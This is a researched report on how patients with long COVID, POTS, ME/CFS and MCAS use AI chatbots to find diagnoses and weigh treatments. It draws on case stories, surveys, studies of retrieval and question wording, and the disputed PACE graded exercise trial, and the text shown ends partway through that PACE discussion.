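# How people with complex chronic illness use AI to research treatments

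## Long COVID, POTS and related illnesses, and what AI tools offer patients

Some people with long COVID and related chronic illnesses use AI chatbots to look up medical research and get ideas about diagnosis and treatment. The illnesses are disabling and can last for years. Few clinicians specialise in them, and most available treatments have little evidence to support them.

### The illnesses and how they overlap

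Long COVID means symptoms that persist for months or years after infection with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. About one in ten infected people develop it, according to *Outcome measures in long COVID clinical trials* (Van Rhijn-Brouwer, de Canson and colleagues, 2026). Most people who are still ill after six months have not recovered two or three years later. Severity ranges from losing the sense of smell to being unable to leave bed or tolerate light and sound. Nobody knows the exact cause, but researchers suspect lingering virus, a disturbed immune system, damage to the lining of blood vessels and faulty energy production in cells, possibly in combinations that vary from person to person.

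Depending on the group studied, at least half of people with long COVID also meet the criteria for myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a disabling illness that often follows an infection. Its central feature is post-exertional malaise (PEM), in which symptoms appear or get worse after physical, mental or emotional effort that the person could once manage easily. PEM may start 12 to 48 hours after the effort and last from hours to months, and some people never get back to their earlier level. The delay makes PEM easy to miss, because a patient can feel fine during a walk and become very ill two days later. Patients try to avoid it by pacing, which means keeping activity within limits they have learned from experience. Exertion during clinical testing can also be risky. Van Rhijn-Brouwer and colleagues cite a study in which most participants with ME/CFS relapsed for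 at least two weeks after a two-day exercise test, and one got worse for over a year.

Postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS) affects the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate heart rate, blood pressure, digestion and temperature. Dysautonomia is the umbrella term for any disorder of these nerves. When someone with POTS stands up, blood pools in the abdomen, pelvis and legs, too little returns to the heart, and the nervous system compensates by making the heart race. The criteria below follow RheumNow's *JAMA Review* (2026), a rheumatology site's summary of an August 2026 review in the medical journal JAMA. A diagnosis requires all of them:

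- a sustained rise in heart rate of at least 30 beats per minute within 10 minutes of standing or of being tilted upright, or at least 40 for people aged 12 to 19;
- no matching fall in blood pressure (a drop of 20 mm Hg or more in the upper reading, or 10 or more in the lower one, points to a different disorder);
- at least three months of symptoms on standing, such as dizziness and palpitations;
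- no other explanation, such as dehydration, anaemia, thyroid disease, an abnormal heart rhythm or a drug side effect.

The test needs little equipment. The patient lies down for five minutes, then stands still while a clinician measures heart rate and blood pressure at 3, 5, 7 and 10 minutes. Blitshteyn (2025) cautions in *Dysautonomia* that a normal result does not exclude other forms of dysautonomia.

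In mast cell activation syndrome (MCAS), immune cells called mast cells release histamine and other chemicals that cause allergic symptoms, without a clear trigger. Patients may flush, itch or have symptoms in several organs at once. MCAS can also set off or worsen PEM and dysautonomia.

These diagnoses often occur together. RheumNow reports that 83% of people with POTS have at least one other condition; 21% have ME/CFS and 9% have MCAS. Between 30% and 40% of POTS cases begin soon after an infection. Estimates of how many people with long COVID have POTS range from 30% to 80%, probably largely because studies enrolled different groups of people and tested them differently. Pam Taub, a cardiologist who led a large POTS trial for RECOVER, the long COVID research programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses a figure of about 31%.

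### Why care is hard to find

Blitshteyn, a neurologist at a dysautonomia clinic, describes a 35-year-old woman with coeliac disease who had felt dizzy, exhausted and unable to concentrate for two years. Tests of her gut found nothing new. A cardiologist recorded her heart rate at 140 beats per minute but found no abnormal rhythm, and a neurologist found no sign of seizures or brain damage. Her primary care physicians suggested depression and anxiety, but she stopped taking an antidepressant because it made her nauseous and dizzier. After checking her symptoms online, she wondered whether she had POTS and went to an autonomic specialist, who gave her a ten-minute standing test that none of her previous doctors had done. Her heart rate rose from 75 to 120 beats per minute in five minutes while her blood pressure stayed the same.

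Registry data suggest that Blitshteyn's teaching case is ordinary. Seeley, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom burden, quality of life, and diagnostic journey*, analysed the records of 500 people with confirmed POTS who had attended a specialist clinic in Adelaide, Australia. On average, these patients waited 6.7 years and saw about five physicians before they were diagnosed. About a quarter waited more than ten years. More than half had gone to an emergency department with their symptoms, and nearly two-thirds had their physical symptoms attributed to anxiety. After diagnosis, their care was still split among an average of 7.5 specialists.

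The 6.7-year average combines an average wait of 1.6 years for people diagnosed between 2019 and 2024 with one of 12.9 years for those diagnosed earlier. Seeley and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition is improving, at least in South Australia. Waits also seem to be shorter in some other places. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Renowned POTS Expert Authors Review Article in JAMA*, a hospital's account of the JAMA review, cites a patient survey in which the typical delay was about two years. However, the Australian registry includes only people who eventually reached a specialist clinic.

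Specialists in POTS and long COVID remain scarce. Lau, Fedorowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Postural Orthostatic Tachycardia Syndrome* that few doctors have expertise in the condition, and Blitshteyn complains that few laboratories can test the autonomic nervous system in detail. Nisha Viswanathan, who directs the long COVID programme at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told The Sick Times, a news site that covers the illness, that few clinicians know it well and fewer still have time to follow research that appears almost daily. Patients can wait months or years for an appointment at a specialist clinic, and many clinics are closing, which lengthens the wait at the rest.

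Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, argues in "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First", a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* of 28 July 2026, that poor access to care explains much of the public's turn to chatbots. He thinks doctors who warn about chatbot errors are right but leave out why patients use the tool. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he wrote, as quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). He also thinks patients' trust depends on practical things such as whether they can get an appointment and how soon somebody answers a message. Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* presents his argument alongside a survey across the 50 US states, in which the share of adults who said they trusted doctors and hospitals a lot fell from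 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Shpiner does not claim that the fall in trust caused the rise in chatbot use.

Polling supports only part of his case. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the previous year. About one in five said one reason was that they could not get an appointment or had no regular provider, and a similar share cited cost. Larger shares wanted a quick answer, information before a visit, or privacy. For the general public, then, convenience seems to matter more than lack of access to care. This is probably different for someone facing a two-year wait for a long COVID clinic, but the poll covers adults in general and cannot confirm it.

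### How little is settled about treatment

Even patients who find a knowledgeable doctor get few firm answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved no drug for POTS, so doctors prescribe off-label, using drugs approved for other conditions: propranolol or ivabradine to slow the heart, midodrine to narrow the blood vessels, and fludrocortisone to increase blood volume. Before drugs, they usually recommend extra salt and fluid, compression garments, and supervised exercise that starts lying down. Recommending exercise is difficult when a patient also has PEM, because clinicians and patients have long disputed whether graded exercise therapy, which increases activity in fixed steps, helps or harms people with PEM.

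Some of these measures have decent support. In one crossover trial, compression cut the rise in heart rate on standing from 39 beats per minute to 23. A 2025 review of POTS treatments, *Systematic literature review*, recommends trying compression, physical training and salt first, and finds that beta blockers (the class that includes propranolol) and ivabradine have the most evidence among the drugs. Researchers have run randomised trials of both propranolol and ivabradine, so RheumNow goes too far in saying that only the non-drug measures have such trials.

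The evidence is unsettled even for better-studied treatments such as ivabradine. *Ivabradine as a treatment for postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome* (2025) reviewed research from 2008 to 2020 and found a single randomised trial, with 22 patients, which favoured the drug. In *A Randomized Crossover Trial of Ivabradine, Propranolol, and Placebo*, Uppal, Deol and colleagues (2026) then gave each participant all three treatments in random order, for four weeks each. On a tilt table, heart rate rose by 36 beats per minute after placebo, 27 after ivabradine and 28 after propranolol. All 22 participants who stated a preference chose one of the drugs over placebo. The effects on symptoms and quality of life were less consistent, and the analysis covers only the 28 women who finished, out of 40 people enrolled.

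The largest trial so far, RECOVER-AUTONOMIC, had a different result. It gave ivabradine or placebo for three months to 181 people who had developed POTS after COVID-19. According to Pharmacy Times' *Heart Rate vs Quality of Life*, the rise in heart rate on standing shrank by 13.6 beats per minute with the drug and 11.0 with placebo, a small but statistically significant difference. Symptom scores improved by 1.4 and 1.1 points, which is no real difference. Participants who took ivabradine and also had coordinated care (regular checks, salt, fluids, compression and advice on activity) did much better than those who took it with usual care. That comparison deserves attention because the researchers planned it in advance, but it is a secondary result from a trial whose main result was negative, and Pharmacy Times goes too far in writing that the study "proves" the value of the combination. Someone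 who asks whether ivabradine works for POTS could get an accurate answer of either yes or no, depending on whether the answer is about heart rate or symptoms and which trial it draws on.

Long COVID has no cure, and the big trials have been disappointing. The Sick Times (2026) reported that by May 2026, three of the first five RECOVER trials had begun to share results, and none of the interventions they tested (the antiviral Paxlovid, ivabradine and computer games) had significantly improved symptoms. The Paxlovid result appeared in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in September, according to ContagionLive's *Paxlovid Shows No Benefit for Long COVID* (2026).

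Most other trials are small. Van Rhijn-Brouwer and colleagues list 68 trials of biomedical treatments for long COVID, some of them unfinished, and 37 of these have or plan fewer than 100 participants. Only 18% of the trials use a questionnaire designed to measure PEM, and a trial that doesn't measure PEM can't show whether a drug relieves or triggers it. None of the trials measures MCAS symptoms, although many people with long COVID reportedly respond to MCAS treatments. The evidence for immune therapies in POTS is even thinner, resting largely on case reports, case series and clinical experience, as the 2025 review *Immunotherapies for postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, other common autonomic disorders* acknowledges.

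### What the AI tools are

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It writes an answer by making such predictions over and over. A chatbot is a language model that people talk to. Prediction alone does not check facts, so a model can produce fluent, confident-sounding text that is false, such as a reference to a study that nobody carried out. This is usually called hallucination. It has become less common as models have improved, but it still happens.

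Many chatbots add a step called retrieval. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches web pages or papers, and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then has access to those documents when it writes its answer, which usually includes links so the reader can check the sources. Retrieval matters in a field that moves quickly. A model whose training data ended in 2025 could describe the 22-person ivabradine trial but would need retrieval to find the 181-person one. Retrieval cannot guarantee that the search found the right papers, or that the model reports them correctly. AI research synthesis is the whole process of using a model to find, summarise and combine studies into an answer.

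General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject and are by far the most widely used AI tools. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. In July 2026 the company gave more users a feature that links ChatGPT to medical records and data from wearable devices, but its usage policy prohibits medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

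Two companies have built assistants for long COVID and similar illnesses. RTHM, a telehealth company, offers one that reads a patient's own description and uploaded medical records, then suggests treatments based on recent research. It runs on general AI models, but RTHM's staff choose which studies it favours and have instructed it not to recommend graded exercise therapy to anyone with suspected PEM. When The Sick Times reported on it, the tool was free and had a few thousand users, while RTHM's clinic cost $1,000 a month. RTHM also sells consultations and prescriptions through an online pharmacy, so it has a commercial interest in the treatments its users seek. Turny, an assistant from the Australian start-up TurnTo, draws on the views of patients and experts as well as on research, and sends users a weekly digest of new studies and trials. Both companies describe their tools' output as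 education and suggestions, and tell users not to treat it as a diagnosis or a prescription.

Literature search tools such as Elicit and Consensus work from databases of academic papers. A user types a question and gets a list of studies and a language model's summary of them. This makes it easier to see which studies an answer is based on. However, the tools do not normally have the user's medical history, so someone whose POTS began at fourteen has to work out whether a trial in people who developed POTS after COVID-19 applies to them.

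## What patients do with AI and what they report

People with complex chronic illness use AI mainly to summarise papers, list possible diagnoses, propose treatments and trials, read test results, track symptoms and prepare for appointments. Most of their reports about it come from news interviews and a few small studies. Large surveys show how common such use is among adults in general.

### The six uses

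Summaries save patients the most reading. The Long Covid Podcast episode *Dr. Google Gets an Upgrade*, which featured a guest from TurnTo, the maker of the Turny assistant, puts the amount of new material on long COVID and ME/CFS at about 10,000 items a week. That count includes interviews and patient discussions as well as research, so the number of papers must be far smaller, but it would still be too many for someone who gets PEM from mental effort.

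When a patient's care is split among several specialists, a chatbot can help by taking the whole history at once and listing conditions that might explain it. Someone then has to find out which of them, if any, the patient has.

Patients ask AI, for example, whether hyperbaric oxygen would suit their symptoms, or whether to discuss low-dose naltrexone (a small dose of a drug for addiction) with their doctor. Some also use AI to suggest treatments. Health Rising's *Low Brain Norepinephrine Levels in ME/CFS and Long COVID Pt. II*, a post on a blog about these illnesses, starts from a finding that patients have low brain levels of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger, and presents ChatGPT's ideas for treating the low levels. A finding like that is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show whether the treatment works.

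Test results often reach patients online before a doctor has explained them. In a KFF poll (2026), 28% of people who had used AI for health called this a major reason for doing so. At a webinar held by RTHM, the telehealth company with a long COVID assistant, users said they had asked the assistant to interpret complicated results and suggest scans that might guide treatment.

Tracking symptoms and preparing for appointments tend to go together. For *The Labor of Storytelling*, Goel, Mott and Ford (2026) interviewed a woman with lupus and myasthenia gravis about living with chronic illness. She tells ChatGPT how she feels on bad days. When a doctor asks how she has been, her first instinct is to answer "fine", but in her log she has found problems she would have left out, for example a week of raised blood pressure, along with a note that electrolyte drinks had helped. Another participant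 had an AI simulate an upcoming appointment, wrote down some of the possible questions and replies, and took the notes with her.

Patients move between these uses over the course of an illness. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep diaries of their AI use for four weeks, then interviewed them. The patients used chatbots to weigh decisions, communicate with clinicians, understand medical language and get emotional support. The researchers had told them at the start that AI should not replace medical care, so the patients may have been more careful than most users.

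### Three searches for a diagnosis

In autumn 2025 The New York Times asked readers how they were using AI for their health. Hundreds replied, and its reporters interviewed dozens of people. Women with complex chronic illnesses stood out in the resulting article, *Doctors couldn’t help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026). Most of those interviewed said they would rather rely on doctors but felt they couldn't.

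Margie Smith, a 70-year-old in North Carolina, fell ill in 2022 with a stubborn cough, breathlessness and severe acid reflux, and once nearly fainted while exercising. She saw an allergist, three lung specialists, an ear, nose and throat doctor and a cardiologist, but felt that none of them worked out how her symptoms fit together. After long conversations with Claude and help from a Facebook group, she concluded that she had long COVID and that it was causing dysautonomia. She now takes AI suggestions to appointments and chooses doctors partly by how they react to them. Her symptoms have become manageable, and she credits both her doctors and Claude. She doesn't think depending on AI for medical advice is a good thing, "but it's the option that's available."

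Patty Costello, a user experience researcher in Idaho, had flares of nausea, diarrhoea, heartburn and fatigue for more than a decade. Several tests showed signs of inflammation, but no doctor could explain it. In 2025 she described her symptoms and the inflammation to ChatGPT, which listed nine possible diagnoses. One was mast cell activation syndrome (MCAS), and what she read about it seemed to fit. She raised it with an allergist, who diagnosed her with MCAS. She now takes medication and estimates that she is about 80% better.

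Caroline Gamwell, a pelvic floor physical therapist in Denver, had lived with spasms and pain since her teens. Doctors had diagnosed anxiety, then fibromyalgia, then chronic fatigue syndrome with psychosomatic symptoms, then fibromyalgia again. She had treated people with fibromyalgia and didn't think she had it. In October 2025 she described her condition to ChatGPT in precise medical terms and asked for ten possible diagnoses. She used her training to reject many of them and argued over the rest in an exchange of more than 12,000 words. One suggestion was pelvic congestion syndrome, a disease of the blood vessels. A procedure confirmed it, she had surgery in January 2026, and her symptoms are gone.

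Gamwell's case has the strongest evidence, because a procedure confirmed the diagnosis and surgery ended the symptoms. An allergist diagnosed Costello, and she estimated for herself how much better she feels. Smith reached her conclusion herself, and the article mentions no test that confirmed it. She also followed advice from several sources, so it is hard to say what helped.

In Costello's and Gamwell's cases, the chatbot supplied candidates and a person with medical training picked the right one. The second step matters because even if one diagnosis on a list of nine is right, the other eight can lead to needless tests, costs and worry. The New York Times notes that many of the success stories it received came from people with medical expertise, and Gamwell wondered how many users would have seen that several of her ten suggestions made no sense. The newspaper also cites an Oxford experiment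 in which people without medical training used chatbots on written cases and answered correctly less than half the time.

### Research for people too ill to read

Summaries and symptom records are probably the most valuable uses of AI for someone who can read for only a few minutes a day. Both spare the patient repeated effort that can bring on post-exertional malaise (PEM). A list of diagnoses may be more valuable on the one occasion when it is right, but most patients won't need one every week.

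Taylor H., 26, had spent about two years in bed or at home with long COVID when The Sick Times interviewed her for a December 2025 article. Tests costing tens of thousands of dollars had mostly come back normal and given her little guidance. She heard about RTHM's assistant on TikTok, tried an early version and now uses it almost daily. She wrote that without AI she can't run her own "smell test" on a treatment, because she is too ill to browse for long or try one drug after another.

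The answers she described carry different risks. One was that she might be a good candidate for a trial of tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, in long COVID. A mistake there would probably do little harm, since trial staff screen everyone who applies. Another was that her runny nose might come from poor sleep rather than a new infection. A new infection could set her recovery back badly, and neither research nor old medical records can show whether she has one. A home COVID test would at least have checked for the most worrying cause.

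Taylor's case also shows a problem with summaries in general. Patients who are too ill to read ten papers gain the most from an AI summary, but they are also the least able to catch its mistakes, because checking it would mean reading those papers.

RTHM's users have other reasons for using its AI assistant too. Jennifer Curtin, the company's co-founder and chief medical officer, says some find it useful for explaining long COVID to doctors who don't know the illness or who put the symptoms down to anxiety. Price also matters to Taylor, who struggles to pay for the care she already has. She uses the assistant for free, though she said she would probably pay for it if she had to. Maya Lindemann, another early tester with long COVID, had considered AI's energy use and suggested that flying around the country to see unhelpful specialists might be worse. Both women volunteered to test the product,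 so they were probably keener on it than the average patient.

Much less is known about Turny's users. TurnTo began with an app where people could discuss complex conditions, starting with cerebral palsy, and charged $2 a week for its AI products after a free trial. When the article appeared, TurnTo had not put The Sick Times in touch with any long COVID users, so the case for Turny is based on the company's own description.

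Ezra Spier, a technology consultant who has long COVID and founded the project Long COVID Studies, is more wary. He agrees that these tools help people get through dense papers but doubts they can spot biased ones. Several peer-reviewed papers conclude that exercise could treat long COVID and ME/CFS, although later studies and many patients' experiences contradict them. General chatbots have no equivalent of RTHM's hand-picked studies. Spier worries most about patients with poor access to care, little scientific training or a desperate need for help, who also have the strongest reasons to ask a chatbot.

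The original version of the New York Times article *When Doctors Couldn't Solve Their Medical Mysteries, They Turned to A.I.* includes Deborah Holcomb, a 62-year-old former electrical engineer in San Diego with ME/CFS. She finds chatbots invaluable for spotting patterns in her symptoms and exploring treatments, and she asks a doctor before making any major change. ChatGPT once suggested "regular exercise" to her. She knew at once that this could make her worse, but someone who had been ill for only a month might not have. She also pointed out that some doctors give the same advice.

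### How trust forms, and what patients still want from each other

The interviews by Goel and colleagues, published in October 2026, go deeper than the news stories but focus more narrowly on how people use AI to explain an illness to doctors, employers and family. The researchers recruited 21 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and spoke to each for about 90 minutes. The participants' illnesses included lupus, Crohn's disease and endometriosis. Two listed chronic fatigue syndrome and none listed long COVID or POTS. Still, many had trouble convincing others of symptoms that nobody can see, a problem that people with POTS would recognise.

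Each participant brought a real situation in which they had struggled to explain their health. They first showed how they had handled it or would handle it, then worked through it again with a prototype that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The prototype went through these steps:

1. A chatbot asked about the illness, and the system turned the answers into short statements for the participant to check.
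2. The participant chose an audience, such as a doctor or a manager, and a tone.
3. The system wrote three versions of the account and listed what it had left out of each one, with reasons.
4. It showed four posts in the style of a patient forum, all of which the model had invented.

Participants mostly described using AI to organize their thoughts before talking to anyone. One would "blurt out everything" and then have the AI sort out what mattered. Another said that during a flare, just typing out her thoughts helped, regardless of how the AI replied. Seven of the 21 participants described or imagined rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI playing the other person.

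People trusted AI more as they used it more. They considered whether earlier answers had been right, whether the sources were credible, whether other models agreed, and how the company treated their data. They liked seeing the prototype's list of statements because they could correct a misunderstanding before it reached the final text. One man sharply criticized a draft for his workplace because it mentioned his medications, which he thought the system should have left out without being told.

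Some of the trust had little to do with accuracy. One woman said the list of statements made her feel "really understood and heard", and others described their AI as a mentor, a friend or a doctor who listens. A system can restate a patient's experience well and still be wrong about the treatment. Patients whose doctors have blamed anxiety for years may find it hard to separate feeling understood from getting accurate advice. Goel and colleagues raise two more concerns. People often turn to AI during a flare or when they have brain fog, when it is harder to check its answers. They also tend to test a system when they start using it and then settle into an opinion, while the company keeps changing the model.

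Alongside AI, participants still used patient communities on Reddit, Facebook and condition-specific forums, because they wanted to hear from people who had lived through the same thing. One participant explained that a chatbot can report that many others have a symptom, but "it hits you differently" when a person says it. Communities also gave practical advice, such as how others had told a supervisor about their illness and what might happen afterwards. In a May poll by KFF (2026), 36% of people who used social media for health information said that learning from others with the same condition or similar experiences was a major reason they did so.

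Participants also complained about forums, citing rude replies, too much to search through, and a feeling of not quite belonging. Many alternated between forums and AI. A forum post might mention a treatment, an AI would help explain it, and a clinician would help judge it. Several wanted AI to find relevant posts for them but did not want generated text passed off as a patient's experience. The study records only the patients' side, so it does not show whether any doctor understood them better as a result.

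### How common it is

Besides KFF's two polls, the main surveys of the general public on AI and health are West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), from a survey with the polling firm Gallup; King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026); and Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | What people said they had done | Share of all adults |
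|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | 5,660 US adults, October–December 2025 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| King's College London | 2,093 UK adults, March 2026 | Used a chatbot for health advice in addition to contacting a GP or other NHS service | 25% |
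| King's College London | Same survey | Used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting one | 15% |
| KFF | 2,480 US adults, May 2026 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Roughly a quarter to a third of US adults use AI for health, depending on the survey question. KFF put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% in June 2024. In the Pew survey, 25% of all adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 20% to understand lab results. Nearly half of the users called the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% said it was not helpful. These ratings are encouraging, but users may have rated wrong answers as helpful because they believed them.

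The West Health survey comes closest to describing the experience of people with a contested illness. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 21% said one reason was that a provider had once dismissed or ignored them. Almost half (46%) said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

Some people also skip care. In the same survey, 14% of recent users said that what the AI told them had led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. In the UK, 21% of those who had used chatbots for health had at some point decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said, although 76% said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek it. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary, but the surveys don't show which. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement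 Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's own account of the US survey, Raynes and Maese convert the 14% into about 14 million adults. That is inconsistent with West Health's estimate that about 66 million people have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is roughly 9 million.

None of these surveys reports separate figures for long COVID or POTS, but an older one does for long COVID. *AI Hesitancy and Acceptability* (Wu, Summers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 888 people recruited through a diabetes community's Facebook page between January and March 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, and 170 of them said they had long COVID. Across the whole sample, only 30% of those who answered thought they were likely to use a health chatbot in the next year, and 11% believed chatbots could give accurate medical advice. Half of those with long COVID wanted a chatbot that could understand their stress and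 emotions, compared with 37% of the others. The questionnaire gave Siri and Alexa as examples of chatbots, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think of today's systems.

There is less research on what people do with the advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries through Prolific in May 2024. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the previous year. Of these, 30 (48%) had followed the advice and 12 (19%) had cross-checked it. Among search engine users, 63% had followed what they found and about half had cross-checked it.

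Yun and Bickmore interpret the chatbot figures as caution. The lower share of users who followed the advice fits that interpretation, but cautious users would presumably check answers more often, and these users checked less. Those who explained how they checked a chatbot's answer mentioned web searches, medical websites, publications and a podcast. None mentioned asking a doctor, the most common way of checking search results. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because there were only 63 chatbot users and under a third of the whole sample reported a chronic illness.

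### Why success stories prove little

Reports like Costello's and Gamwell's show that a chatbot can help to find a diagnosis that doctors missed, but not how often this happens. People chose whether to answer the newspaper's request, and someone whose search ended in successful surgery has a much better story than someone who got ten useless suggestions and gave up. Patients and journalists also retell the good stories. People who were misled may never find out, those who became much sicker may be too ill to reply to a journalist, and nobody is counting either group.

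Suppose ten people write to a newspaper to say that a chatbot found the right diagnosis for them. If 20 people tried, half succeeded, which would be an astonishing result for illnesses that specialists had failed to identify. If 2,000 tried, only one in 200 succeeded. The ten letters would look the same in both cases. Now suppose that 20 of the 2,000 got worse after acting on a wrong suggestion, and none of them wrote in. Readers would see ten successes and no failures, although AI had harmed twice as many people as it had helped.

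Knowing how many patients tried AI would still not show whether it helped, because some would have found the answer that year anyway, through a new doctor or a friend with the same illness. If ten in every 2,000 patients who never use AI find an answer in a year, the chatbot in the example added nothing. Costello had been ill for more than ten years without a diagnosis, so such luck seems unlikely in her case, but it can't be ruled out for every story.

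Reports that a treatment worked are even weaker evidence. Symptoms of long COVID and POTS rise and fall, and people tend to try something new when they feel worst, so many would improve a little whatever they took. In the largest ivabradine trial, symptoms improved about as much on placebo as on the drug. A patient who tried a treatment on a chatbot's advice could therefore improve and sincerely report that the advice was right, even if the treatment had no effect. To find out how often AI helps, researchers would have to enrol patients before they start using it, follow all of them, including those who give up, and compare them with similar patients who don't use it.

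## How an AI system turns a disputed literature into a treatment suggestion

Suppose a woman with long COVID often becomes very ill two days after a long walk. She asks a research chatbot, "Does exercise help chronic fatigue?" Her wording, the search for papers, the model's summary and any medical records the system uses can each affect the advice she reads. The question is hard for the system to answer because researchers have argued about exercise for years, and bad advice could put her in bed for weeks.

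### From the question to the summary

Tracy Duvall built a chatbot that summarises research on ME/CFS, and explains its workings on a web page, *ME/CFS Research Chatbot*. It uses about 7,000 abstracts, the short summaries that appear at the top of scientific papers. They come from PubMed, the NIH's database of medical research, and every one of them mentions "myalgic encephalomyelitis" or "chronic fatigue syndrome". A question goes through these steps:

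1. Software converts the question into a large set of numbers that represents its meaning. Duvall has already converted every abstract in the same way. "I am tired" and "I feel fatigued" get similar numbers, so the search can find papers that use different words from the user's.
2. The system selects the 250 abstracts whose numbers are closest to the question's. Duvall settled on 250 by trial and error.
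3. It sends the question and the abstracts, with their titles and dates, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. Standing instructions tell the model to use only these studies, to be comprehensive and friendly, to explain complicated ideas, and to warn users not to rely on the answer for medical advice.
4. The model writes the answer.
5. If the user asks a follow-up question, the system counts it twice to give it more weight, adds it to the earlier conversation and searches for a new set of 250 abstracts.

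The search ranks abstracts by how closely they resemble the question, so a badly designed exercise trial can rank as high as a good one. The instructions allow the model to ignore irrelevant studies, but they don't include considering a study's size, design quality or participants. The model also doesn't receive the full papers, where researchers describe their participants in detail. Duvall left them out because of copyright and computing costs, and because longer papers might have counted for more. Long COVID papers that contain neither of the two search terms are missing altogether.

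Duvall warns users that a chatbot's main weakness is that its answers depend more on how many papers support a claim than on how good those papers are. If 100 papers are wrong about something and one is right, the chatbot will probably repeat the mistake.

### How wording changes the answer

The woman asked about "chronic fatigue" and left out the delayed crash, a sign of post-exertional malaise (PEM). Her wording matches trials of exercise for fatigue. If she had asked whether exercise is safe for someone who gets worse two days after activity, the search would probably have found more papers on PEM.

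The wording of a question can also change how a model summarises documents it already has. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) with eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models trial abstracts from reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, and asked about each treatment in positive and negative forms, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model judged whether each pair of answers reached the same conclusion.

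The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question. The gap was wider in scripted four-turn conversations, in which the user cited a friend's experience and then announced a decision. In those, agreement was 78.4% when both questions were positive and 70.7% when one was negative. Questions in plain language did no worse than questions in technical language.

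Wording has a small effect compared with the variation between runs. Almost a quarter of the answers disagreed even when the question was identical, although some disagreements were minor, such as "no difference" versus "uncertain". The test probably understates the effect of wording in everyday use, because every version of a question came with the same abstracts. In a system like Duvall's, a leading question would also affect the search, as would everything the user had said earlier in the conversation.

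The name used for the illness may also affect the answer. In *OpenAi's new ChatGPT*, a thread on the patient forum Science for ME, a member asked ChatGPT whether Simon Wessely or his critics were right. Wessely is a British psychiatrist known for emphasising psychological factors in the illness. ChatGPT replied that both views had merit when the member wrote "CFS", but that the critics were largely right when the member wrote "ME/CFS". The member posted this no later than May 2024 and didn't say which version of ChatGPT they used.

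One explanation is that people who write "CFS" and people who write "ME/CFS" tend to hold different views, and the model learned the association from their text. However, another member asked Claude the same question several times, and the answers varied without a steady pattern, so the difference between a single pair of ChatGPT answers could be chance.

### The dispute over graded exercise

NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, defines graded exercise therapy as finding a level of activity the patient can manage and then increasing the time spent active in fixed steps. The theory is that inactivity has made patients unfit, which makes effort feel harder, so they avoid activity and lose more fitness. If this is right, gradual exercise should break the cycle, but if exertion makes patients ill in some other way, the fixed steps could repeatedly push them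 past their limits.

The most influential test of the therapy was PACE, a British trial of 641 adults with chronic fatigue syndrome. All of them could see specialist doctors. One group had only this care, and each of the other three also had one therapy, which was graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking therapy that here addressed fears about activity) or adaptive pacing therapy, in which patients matched their activity to their energy. Participants needed to have had disabling fatigue as their main symptom for at least six months. They did not need to have PEM, although many probably did.

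In 2011 the PACE trial investigators reported that graded exercise and CBT moderately improved fatigue and physical function. Two years later, in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial*, they reported that patients given either therapy were more likely to recover. But they had changed their definitions of improvement and recovery since publishing their plan in 2007. In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) recalculated the results under the original definitions, using data released after a freedom of information request.

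| Result after one year | Graded exercise | CBT | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, published definition | 61% | 59% | 45% |
| Improved, original definition | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, original definition | 4% | 7% | 3% |

The original definition of recovery required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, and the published one required 60. Since people could join the trial with a score of up to 65, someone could meet this part of the published definition without improving.

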